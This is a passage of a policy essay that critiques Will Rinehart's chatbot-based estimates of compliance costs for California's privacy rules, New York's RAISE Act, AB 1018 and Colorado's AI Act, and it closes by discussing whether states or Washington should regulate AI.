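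The agency soon cut its cost estimate further. After business groups, lawmakers and Governor Newsom complained about the cost, the board narrowed the rules in May 2025. Carrier Management (2025) reported that staff expected the changes to cut the first-year cost of the automated-decision rules from $834 million to $143 million, and that 90 percent of the affected businesses would no longer be covered. The changes also let a firm reuse a risk assessment it had written for another state's law, according to the California Privacy Protection Agency's *Final Statement of Reasons and Updated Informative Digest*. So costs need not double when a second state passes a similar rule. The agency's final ten-year estimate for the whole package was $4.8 billion.

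### Chatbots as compliance officers

Official estimates of paperwork are often guesses, and Rinehart wanted to know whether language models could do better. He asked ChatGPT, Claude and Grok to act as a compliance officer at a regulated company and estimate the hours needed to comply in the first year and each year after.

Besides the California rules, he tested a reporting rule that the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security proposed under President Biden's executive order. It would have required companies with very advanced models or very large computing clusters to report quarterly. The table gives hours per firm. Rinehart reports one combined range for Claude and Grok on risk assessments, so it appears under both.

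| | Official | ChatGPT | Claude | Grok |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk assessments, first year | 120 | 90–250 | 400–580 | 400–580 |
| Risk assessments, each later year | 18–36 | 40–150 | 150–240 | 150–240 |
| Automated decisions, first year | 240–360 | 80–300 | 450–640 | 480–730 |
| Federal reporting, first year | 333 | 280 | 1,140 | 380 |

ChatGPT's first-year estimates don't support Rinehart's conclusion that the models "consistently predicted much higher compliance costs" than officials did. Its figure for the federal rule is below the official one, its range for automated decisions is mostly below, and its range for risk assessments starts below and ends above. The models' estimates were more consistently above the official ones for later years, though ChatGPT's 40 to 150 hours a year for automated decisions overlaps the official 36 to 108. By September, Rinehart was describing the finding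 more accurately, saying that the first-year estimates were usually close and the later ones were much higher.

He has a point about the official numbers. Behnke and colleagues got the 240 to 360 hours for automated decisions by assuming four to six hours a day for 60 working days, based on their own understanding of the rule. They also admit they have no reliable way to tell how many firms will need to update a risk assessment. Rinehart cites a 2018 Government Accountability Office review that found one federal paperwork estimate too low by as much as $270 million. But the same review found another too high by more than 12 million hours, so it is evidence that agencies estimate badly in both directions.

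The comparison with the models may also be mismatched, because Behnke and colleagues counted only the work that the new rules would add. They say that a complete risk assessment usually takes several people months of work, but that existing law already required most of it. The 120 hours cover organizing and documenting the results. If Claude and Grok were estimating the whole job, 400 hours and 120 hours could both be right.

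The federal figure is also uncertain. The Bureau estimated a total of 5,000 hours a year for "between zero and 15 companies", and Rinehart divided by 15 to get 333 hours per company. With five companies, the same total would be 1,000 hours each, close to Claude's 1,140. Three industry groups told the Bureau that 5,000 hours was too low. They may have been right, but they had an interest in a higher estimate because their members would have had to file the reports.

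His dollar comparison widens the gap further. Rinehart says Claude's and Grok's estimates of the hours make risk assessments ten times as expensive as the official estimate. But the model-based total covers all 52,326 firms, while the official one averages the three guesses and so covers about 30,500. With the same number of firms, the models' figure is about six times the official one.

### RAISE and the $100 million model

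In June 2025 Rinehart used a similar method on the RAISE Act. The models' estimates ranged from 1,070 to 2,810 hours in the first year and from 280 to 1,600 hours in each later year. He described the first-year work as "effectively requiring a full-time employee", which is about right.

This is a small cost for the companies concerned. Even at $395 an hour, 2,810 hours cost $1.1 million and 1,600 hours cost about $630,000. The bill applied to developers of models that cost at least $100 million to train, so the first year of compliance would cost about 1 percent of the cost of one training run. Zvi Mowshowitz, who supported the bill, called the burden "a tiny fraction of overall costs" and challenged opponents to name a required task that was not worth doing. Kevin Frazier said more generally in a Lawfare discussion that the largest AI companies already have big compliance teams, so new rules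 cost them little relative to revenue.

Rinehart's estimate of staff hours leaves out auditors' fees and the cost of delay. Releasing a model a few weeks late could cost a developer far more than a compliance officer's salary, so he could have built a stronger case on delay. His estimate also applies to the bill as it stood before the 2026 amendment. The final law still requires developers to disclose incidents within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026).

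### AB 1018 and the trillions

Rinehart's largest cost estimates are for AB 1018, which would regulate automated decisions in much of the economy. In *The Hidden Price Tag of California's AI Oversight Bill* (Rinehart, 2025), he asked ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok to estimate the hours of compliance work and choose the wages. The resulting ten-year costs per firm range from $620,000 to $8.3 million, with most between $2 million and $6 million. The lowest is Gemini's estimate for a deployer (a business that uses a system on the public), and the highest is Claude's for a developer.

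These totals are also too high for the yearly costs he describes. The highest first-year estimate is Claude's, at $132,000, and Claude's annual costs for developers nearly double in 2030, when outside audits begin. If a developer paid $132,000 a year until 2030 and twice that from then on, ten years would cost less than $2.3 million, even without discounting. A total of $8.3 million would require an average of $830,000 a year, more than six times Claude's first-year figure. That total is at least 3.6 times what the yearly costs add up to, and the gap would be larger if costs fell after the first year, as they did in his earlier estimates.

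To get a total for California, Rinehart asked each model which industries the bill would cover. Gemini listed 19 types of business and Claude listed 92. He matched the lists to state statistics and multiplied the cost per firm by the number of businesses in each category. Then he repeated the calculation assuming that only 5 percent of those businesses would have to comply, and found that costs "may very well be in the trillions."

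That cannot be right either. Some firms would pay as both developers and deployers, but even if every firm paid twice the $2.3 million maximum, or $4.6 million, a total cost of $1 trillion would require about 217,000 firms. If those firms were 5 percent of the businesses in the affected industries, California would have more than 4 million such businesses, or one for every nine residents.

Rinehart warns that these numbers are rough, calls the 5 percent "a blunt measure", and writes that the economy-wide figures are sure to exceed the real cost. But he puts "billions to low trillions" near the top of the article, and his argument depends on the inflated cost per firm. His example of harm is a community bank that might give up automated credit scoring "rather than spend $3 million on compliance infrastructure".

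His better evidence comes from the state's own fiscal analysis, which does not depend on chatbots. UC Health, the University of California's hospital system, expected to spend $42 million at first and $24 million a year after that. The State Controller's Office expected to spend $3.6 million by 2028 and to need five to seven security staff at the start. Agencies that want a bigger budget have a reason to estimate high, but these figures show that a large organization could spend millions. The chatbots' estimates covered a single automated system, and a hospital network may run dozens. So $2 million to $6 million could be right for a big company, although it does not follow from Rinehart's inputs. It would be far too high for most small companies.

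Like RAISE, the bill has changed since he estimated its cost. Amendments in 2026 narrowed it substantially, according to OCBC (2026), a business group that still opposes it.

### Can a language model estimate compliance hours?

Rinehart took the idea of role-playing with language models from a 2024 study by Park and colleagues, who used them to simulate 1,052 real people. They gave the models interviews with those people and then measured how closely the simulated answers matched the real ones. Rinehart's simulated compliance officers were not based on real people, and he had no record of actual hours to compare with their answers.

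Agreement among chatbots is also weak evidence, because they are trained on much of the same text, including law firms' warnings about how demanding new rules will be. Rinehart marked incorrect calculations in the AB 1018 transcripts and noticed that Grok's wage breakdown, which averages about $80 an hour, did not match the $65 and $70 rates it used. An anonymous Claude transcript, *New York RAISE Act Compliance Analysis*, lists eight tasks that add up to between 800 and 1,115 hours a year but gives the total as 1,200 to 1,600.

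Newer models make fewer slips of this kind, but their estimates still need to be checked against real records. Many firms have already done similar risk assessments under Europe's privacy law, and their timesheets and invoices would show how much time and money the work took. A researcher could ask a model to predict the hours without seeing those records, separately for small and large firms, and check whether its estimates are consistently too high or too low. The test should include some rules that took effect after the model's training ended, so that the model could not recall published costs. The researcher should also ask for separate estimates of the whole job and of the work a new rule adds. If a model did well on past rules, its estimate for a new bill would deserve some weight. Until then, a chatbot's answer is mainly useful for listing tasks an official may have forgotten.

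Even a model that correctly estimated this year's hours could be wrong about the next ten years. *Automated Compliance* (2026), a working paper from the Institute for Law & AI, argues that AI will make some compliance tasks cheaper and proposes that some rules take effect only once AI tools can automate compliance with them. Such a change would matter for Rinehart's estimates because his most consistent finding concerns later years. At 240 hours a year, the upper figure from Claude and Grok, a firm would spend 2,160 hours on risk assessments in years two to ten. If the work shrank by 20 percent annually after the second year, the total would be about 1,040 hours.

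### Costs without benefits

Rinehart writes that his totals do not prove the costs unjustified. But he leaves out the benefits, which the assessment he used for California's privacy rules also estimated. The California Department of Finance (2024) summarized that assessment as finding average costs of $1 billion a year and average benefits of $18.6 billion. For the narrower final rules, the California Privacy Protection Agency's *Economic and Fiscal Impact Statement* gives ten-year benefits of $282 billion, almost 60 times the cost.

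The agency's benefit estimates deserve as much suspicion as Rinehart's cost estimates. According to a study commissioned by business interests and reported in CalChamber's *Proposed Privacy Regulations Will Hurt Business, Consumers* (2024), the agency overstated savings and understated costs. The agency's projected savings come from reduced cybercrime and reach $111 billion in 2037, but Californians reported only $2.2 billion in cybercrime losses to the FBI in 2023. Many victims never report a crime, but that alone is unlikely to explain a fiftyfold difference. These savings also don't help justify the automated-decision rule, because Behnke and colleagues put no dollar value on that rule's benefits.

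A cost estimate can still show how large the benefits would need to be. If every covered firm had to comply with the original automated-decision rule, the corrected upper cost of $4.9 billion would come to about $14 a year for each of California's 39 million residents, and Rinehart's published $49 billion would come to almost $140. Many people might pay $14 a year for the right to refuse a computer's decision about a job or a loan, but far fewer would pay $140.

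## What does he say about Colorado, automated decisions and who should regulate AI?

The California privacy rules and AB 1018, which account for nearly all the billions in Rinehart's estimates, cover automated decisions about people. Laws of this kind apply to thousands of employers, landlords, banks and hospitals, whose software may be simple and years old, while a frontier law such as SB 53 applies to a handful of developers and tries to prevent rare disasters. Each mistake in an automated decision, such as a rejected job application, does limited damage, but one system can repeat it across thousands of people. *Mapping AI Policy* (2026) puts bias in automated decisions and security threats in separate categories of harm.

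The second kind of law does better on Rinehart's own test for legislation. In May 2024 he wrote that lawmakers should match their solutions to "clearly established harms", and he thought SB 1047 failed that test. Unlawful rejection by software is an established harm. In 2023 the tutoring company iTutorGroup paid $365,000 to settle a federal lawsuit over software that rejected women aged 55 or older and men 60 or older. So Rinehart can't dismiss a bill like AB 1018 as speculative, and his case against it is about design and cost.

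### One set of rules for restaurants and lenders

As of July 2025, Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan's AB 1018 covered any process "derived from machine learning, statistical modeling, data analytics, or artificial intelligence" that produced a simplified output (such as a score or recommendation), assisted or replaced human judgment, and materially affected people. The bill's duties applied when someone used such a system for a consequential decision, which included decisions about jobs, housing, health care and credit, but also utilities, elections and internet access.

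Developers would have to assess a system before release and every year afterward, explain its limits to customers, appoint a compliance officer, and, from 2030, submit to outside audits. Deployers would have to tell people about the system and let them correct their data, appeal, or ask for a human decision. Large deployers would also need audits.

Rinehart first objects that this definition covers almost any calculation a business makes. His strongest evidence comes from California's State Water Board, which called the definition vague and warned that it could include Excel workbooks. A workbook that only adds up columns would fall outside it, but one that scores applicants for a benefit could fall inside. That breadth is partly deliberate, since a bad spreadsheet formula can lead to a refusal as unfair as one from a neural network, and a law limited to advanced software would encourage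 firms to use crude tools. But the vagueness the board complained about is a real problem, because an agency that can't tell which of its workbooks count has to review all of them.

He also objects that the bill would put similar duties on a restaurant's scheduling software and a bank's loan software. A schedule affects a waiter's pay, but a bad week's schedule is easier to put right than a refused mortgage. Legislators could have required notice in both cases and yearly testing only for the lender. The bill did make some distinctions, according to Rinehart's own summary. It limited deployer audits to large organizations and allowed exceptions to the right to a human decision in financial services and medical emergencies.

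Those exceptions weaken his two examples of harm. In one, a community bank gives up automated credit scoring, and the underserved borrowers it was reaching lose access to credit. In the other, a hospital goes back to slower manual triage. The reasoning behind the bank example is sound, because a fixed compliance cost is higher per loan for a small bank. If compliance cost $20,000 a year, a bank making 200 automated loans would pay $100 per loan, while a bank making 200,000 would pay 10 cents. But federal law already requires lenders to tell applicants why they were rejected, so the bank would already be doing part of what compliance requires.

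A union and an advocacy group, Service Employees International Union California and TechEquity Action, sponsored the bill, according to the California Senate Rules Committee (2025). In the *1018 Legislative Update* (2025) from Assemblymember Bauer-Kahan's office, TechEquity's Samantha Gordon calls the bill's protections simple: companies would test their tools for bias and tell people when AI plays a role in critical decisions about them. The strongest reason for such notices is that people rejected by software seldom know it. The iTutorGroup case began because an applicant applied again with a later birth date and got an interview. Few applicants do this, and those who don't have little reason to suspect that a company broke the law.

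Rinehart replies that lawmakers wrongly assume human oversight "automatically produces better outcomes". He is right that a reviewer who approves whatever the software recommends adds cost but no protection. That is a good argument against requiring a human reviewer everywhere, but not against notices or bias tests, which don't depend on a reviewer.

The Assembly passed AB 1018 by 50 votes to 16 in June 2025. In September Bauer-Kahan postponed it to the next year for talks with Governor Newsom and more than 70 opponents (CalMatters, 2025). A month later Newsom vetoed SB 7, a related bill that would have stopped employers from relying solely on software to fire or discipline workers. He shared its author's concerns but called its rules overly broad, according to Bloomberg Government's *California Governor Vetoes Bill on AI Use in Worker Discipline* (2025). Newsom was therefore receptive to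 complaints about breadth like Rinehart's.

AB 1018 returned in August 2026 in a narrower form, with an exemption for some organizations covered by federal health privacy law. According to FastDemocracy, it was ready for a final Senate vote on August 30, a day before the session ended. The Senate did not pass it in time, and the *Bill Tracker* of the California Hospital Association, which opposed the bill, lists it as dead.

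### Colorado passes a law and then replaces it

Colorado enacted a broad law of this type, the 2024 AI Act (SB 24-205). It applied to any AI system that "makes, or is a substantial factor in making, a consequential decision", as quoted in Orrick's *Colorado Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024). Developers and deployers had to use reasonable care to protect people from algorithmic discrimination, meaning unlawful differences in treatment or outcome caused by the software. Developers had to supply the documents their customers needed for an impact assessment, which is a written review of possible harms and the steps taken against them. Deployers had to carry out these assessments every year, run a risk management program and tell people how they used AI.

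Rinehart's only known comment on Colorado's act is one sentence from March 2025. He wrote that California's official assessment of its privacy rules "offers a lower bound" for costs elsewhere, because Colorado's law and a Connecticut proposal contained similar provisions. This is more plausible for the cost per firm, since Colorado also required a continuing risk management program. It cannot be true of the total cost, because Colorado has far fewer firms to regulate than California.

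Other critics did try to model the act's effects. The Common Sense Institute (2025), a Colorado research group that favors free enterprise, forecast a loss of roughly 40,000 jobs in 2030 if production costs rose by 1 percent in six industries, including finance and health care. But the institute assumed the 1 percent rise, and its forecast gives no evidence that the act would cause one.

When Governor Jared Polis signed the act, he worried about its "complex compliance regime" and a patchwork of state rules, and asked for a federal approach, according to Littler's *Colorado's Landmark AI Legislation Would Create Significant Compliance Burden*. Legislators postponed the start from February to June 30, 2026, then replaced the act with SB 26-189 that May. Marmor, Serafino and Sisto (2026), in *Colorado Governor Signs SB 189, Significantly Amending the State's AI Law*, describe the mandatory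 risk management programs and annual impact assessments as two of the old law's most burdensome requirements. The new law drops both and has special provisions for insurers, creditors and health care organizations.

The law's remaining duties are mostly to inform people. Businesses must give notice when an automated tool materially influences a consequential decision, and must explain more on request if the decision goes against the person. The attorney general can seek fines of up to $20,000, or $50,000 for repeated violations, but consumers cannot sue under the law, according to Chambers' *Artificial Intelligence 2026* (2026). The law starts on January 1, 2027, unless a lawsuit by Elon Musk's company xAI delays it, according to Davis Wright Tremaine (2026).

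These changes reduce paperwork and allow more for differences between industries, which is broadly in line with Rinehart's criticism of AB 1018. They show that a governor and legislature who had supported a broad law came to think it was too demanding. They don't confirm anyone's cost estimates, because the original duties never took effect and no firm had to report what full compliance cost.

The merits alone did not decide the outcome. In Kiowa County Press' *'Massive amounts of money' doomed Colorado's landmark 2024 AI law, sponsor says*, the act's sponsor, state senator Robert Rodriguez, blamed "massive amounts of money" spent against it and said the narrower bill reflected the Trump administration's different direction on AI. Bloomberg Government's *Colorado Joins States Favoring AI Disclosure Over Audit Mandates* also cites White House pressure as one reason states were moving from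 audits toward notices. Colorado still kept a specific AI law, which people who think existing law is enough would consider unnecessary.

### Is existing law enough?

Rinehart set out that alternative in AEI's *AI's Automatic Stabilizers* (March 2024). The title borrows a term from economics for programs such as unemployment insurance, which cushion a recession without a new vote in Congress. Following a paper by Adam Thierer, a technology analyst at the R Street Institute, he argues that six existing mechanisms will restrain AI in the same way. The last column of the table adds when each usually takes effect.

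| Mechanism | Rinehart's example | When it works |
|---|---|---|
| Consumer protection | The Federal Trade Commission and state attorneys general can punish deceptive practices | Usually after a product reaches the public |
| Property and contract law | Copyright suits against OpenAI, Microsoft and others | After an alleged breach, though contracts set terms in advance |
| Tort law | Injured people can sue for compensation | After an injury, though the threat of a suit deters |
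| Product recalls | A 2023 recall of more than 300,000 Teslas | After sale, but before further accidents |
| Insurance | Higher premiums for riskier uses | Before harm, if insurers can estimate the risk |
| Existing agencies | A warning to banks about unhelpful chatbots | Before or after, depending on the agency's powers |

Rinehart adds a seventh brake on AI, a "subtle bias towards persons" throughout the law. He cites a federal court ruling that upheld North Carolina's restriction on drone operators who made maps without a surveyor's license, and freight railroads' fight against mandates to keep two people on each train. This is odd evidence for a free-market analyst to offer, because such rules slow AI down by protecting existing occupations, whether or not the machine is dangerous.

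The list is most convincing for familiar wrongs. The International Center for Law & Economics' *AI Regulation and the Case for a Federal Moratorium* also argues that biased hiring is discrimination whether a manager or an algorithm makes the decision. The federal government used a 1967 age discrimination law to pursue iTutorGroup. But people who don't know that software rejected them cannot easily use their rights, and a notice law fixes that at little cost.

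Enforcement can also weaken without a change in the law. In April 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to give low priority to disparate-impact cases, in which a neutral-looking practice does unjustified harm to a protected group. Much algorithmic bias takes that form, because developers rarely program bias on purpose. Some private plaintiffs and states can still sue, but enforcement that depends on a president's priorities is less automatic than Rinehart's comparison suggests.

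Tort law also has limits. Even Frazier (2025), a critic of New York's bill, writes in *Regulatory Misalignment and the RAISE Act* that suits based on reasonableness standards often deal poorly with harms caused by AI. In a catastrophe, a company can lose no more than it is worth, even if the damage is far greater. Suppose a company worth $50 billion has a 1 percent chance of causing $1 trillion in damage. The expected harm is $10 billion, but the company's expected liability is only 1 percent of $50 billion, or $500 million. A safeguard that removed the danger would be worth up to $10 billion to society but only $500 million to the company.

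Insurance doesn't close that gap unless the law requires enough coverage, and insurers have no record of past AI catastrophes to base premiums on. Recalls don't help either once strangers have copied a model's weights. Rinehart's six mechanisms are a better answer to AB 1018 than to SB 1047, since they handle frequent, modest harms far better than rare, enormous ones.

His AEI colleague Howell (2026) argues for a more active version of this idea in *Should We Regulate Frontier AI or the Sectors Using It?* She says that managing risk in the industries that use AI matters as much as managing the risks of frontier models, and that frontier developers cannot be expected to manage risk alone. A bank regulator could then set tests for credit scoring, while labor law covered restaurant schedules. That would meet Rinehart's objection to uniform duties, but someone would have to write the sector rules,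 and Congress or the states might have to give regulators the power.

### Washington or the states?

On catastrophic risk, Rinehart wrote in September 2024 that if frontier models are as dangerous as some people claim, California should leave them alone because they are "the purview of the federal government". There is a good case for this, since an engineered disease would not stop at a state border, and federal agencies hold the classified knowledge needed to test whether a model could help build a nuclear weapon. But this is a reason for Congress to pass a law, and states may reasonably act until it does.

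He had mixed views on the federal approach at the time. The US Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute had just announced agreements giving it access to new OpenAI and Anthropic models before release. He called this "far better than SB 1047" but said he could not imagine that the growing ties between developers and government were a good thing. He did not say what Congress should require instead.

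He makes his legal argument against state action only briefly, writing in August 2024 that SB 1047 likely violated the dormant Commerce Clause. Under this doctrine, courts infer from Congress's constitutional power over trade between the states that a state may not unduly obstruct that trade, even when Congress has passed no law. Vanderbilt Law School's *HAL 9000 Among the Several States* notes the irony that judges could use the doctrine to strike down the AI laws that Congress chose to leave standing.

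When courts strike down a state law for interfering with interstate trade, it is usually because the law discriminates against businesses from other states or burdens that trade far more than it benefits the state's own residents. SB 1047 applied equally to developers everywhere, and several of the largest are Californian, so discrimination would have been hard to show.

The second route became harder in 2023, when the Supreme Court upheld a California ban on selling pork from tightly confined pigs, even though nearly all the pork came from other states. Rinehart did not mention that case. A challenger could still have argued that SB 1047's costs to the national AI industry outweighed its benefits to Californians, but "likely" overstates that argument's chances.

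Rinehart has no known published position on the 2025 moratorium or on later plans for preemption, but Thierer, who favors federal limits on state AI laws, has used his numbers in that debate. In testimony to the House Judiciary Committee, Thierer cited both of Rinehart's articles on compliance costs, including the one with totals about ten times too high.

The moratorium covered automated decision systems as well as AI models, according to the R Street Institute, so it would have suspended Colorado's act along with any state law on frontier models. Before the Senate rejected it, supporters had cut its length from ten years to five and tied it to federal broadband money, according to the Institute for Law & AI. Rinehart's view that dangerous models are a federal matter fits a national safety law much better than it fits the moratorium, which offered no federal rules to replace the state ones.

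Later attempts have not settled the question. Congress left preemption out of the defense bill for 2026, and Trump's December 2025 order then directed his administration to act against the "most onerous" state laws (Axios, *Trump signs executive order targeting state AI laws*, 2025). After the November 2026 elections, Londono expected members of Congress to want stricter rules than the president would sign (*The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, 2026).

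The number of state AI bills exaggerates the difficulty of complying with state rules, though supporters of preemption usually cite it as evidence that companies cannot cope with 50 sets of them. States considered more than 1,000 AI bills in 2025 and enacted a little over 100, according to CSIS's *Targeting State AI Laws Undermines, Rather than Advances, U.S. Technology Leadership*. Many of those concern matters such as deepfakes, where the duty may fall on the person who publishes a fake rather than the company that built the model. California and New York now have similar laws on frontier models.

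But the number of state AI laws is growing. Brennen (2026), in *Where State AI Legislation Stands Half Way Into 2026*, counted more than 100 new ones in more than half the states by July 1. CSIS, which opposes the White House's campaign against such laws, concedes that differing state privacy laws already impose a significant burden.

The burden depends on how much the states' rules differ. California officially estimates that a first risk assessment takes 120 hours and a yearly update takes 18 to 36. If ten states each required a separate assessment, a firm would spend 1,200 hours. If the other nine accepted California's version with changes that took no longer than an update, it would spend between 282 and 444. States could achieve most of that reduction by accepting each other's assessments, without waiting for Congress.
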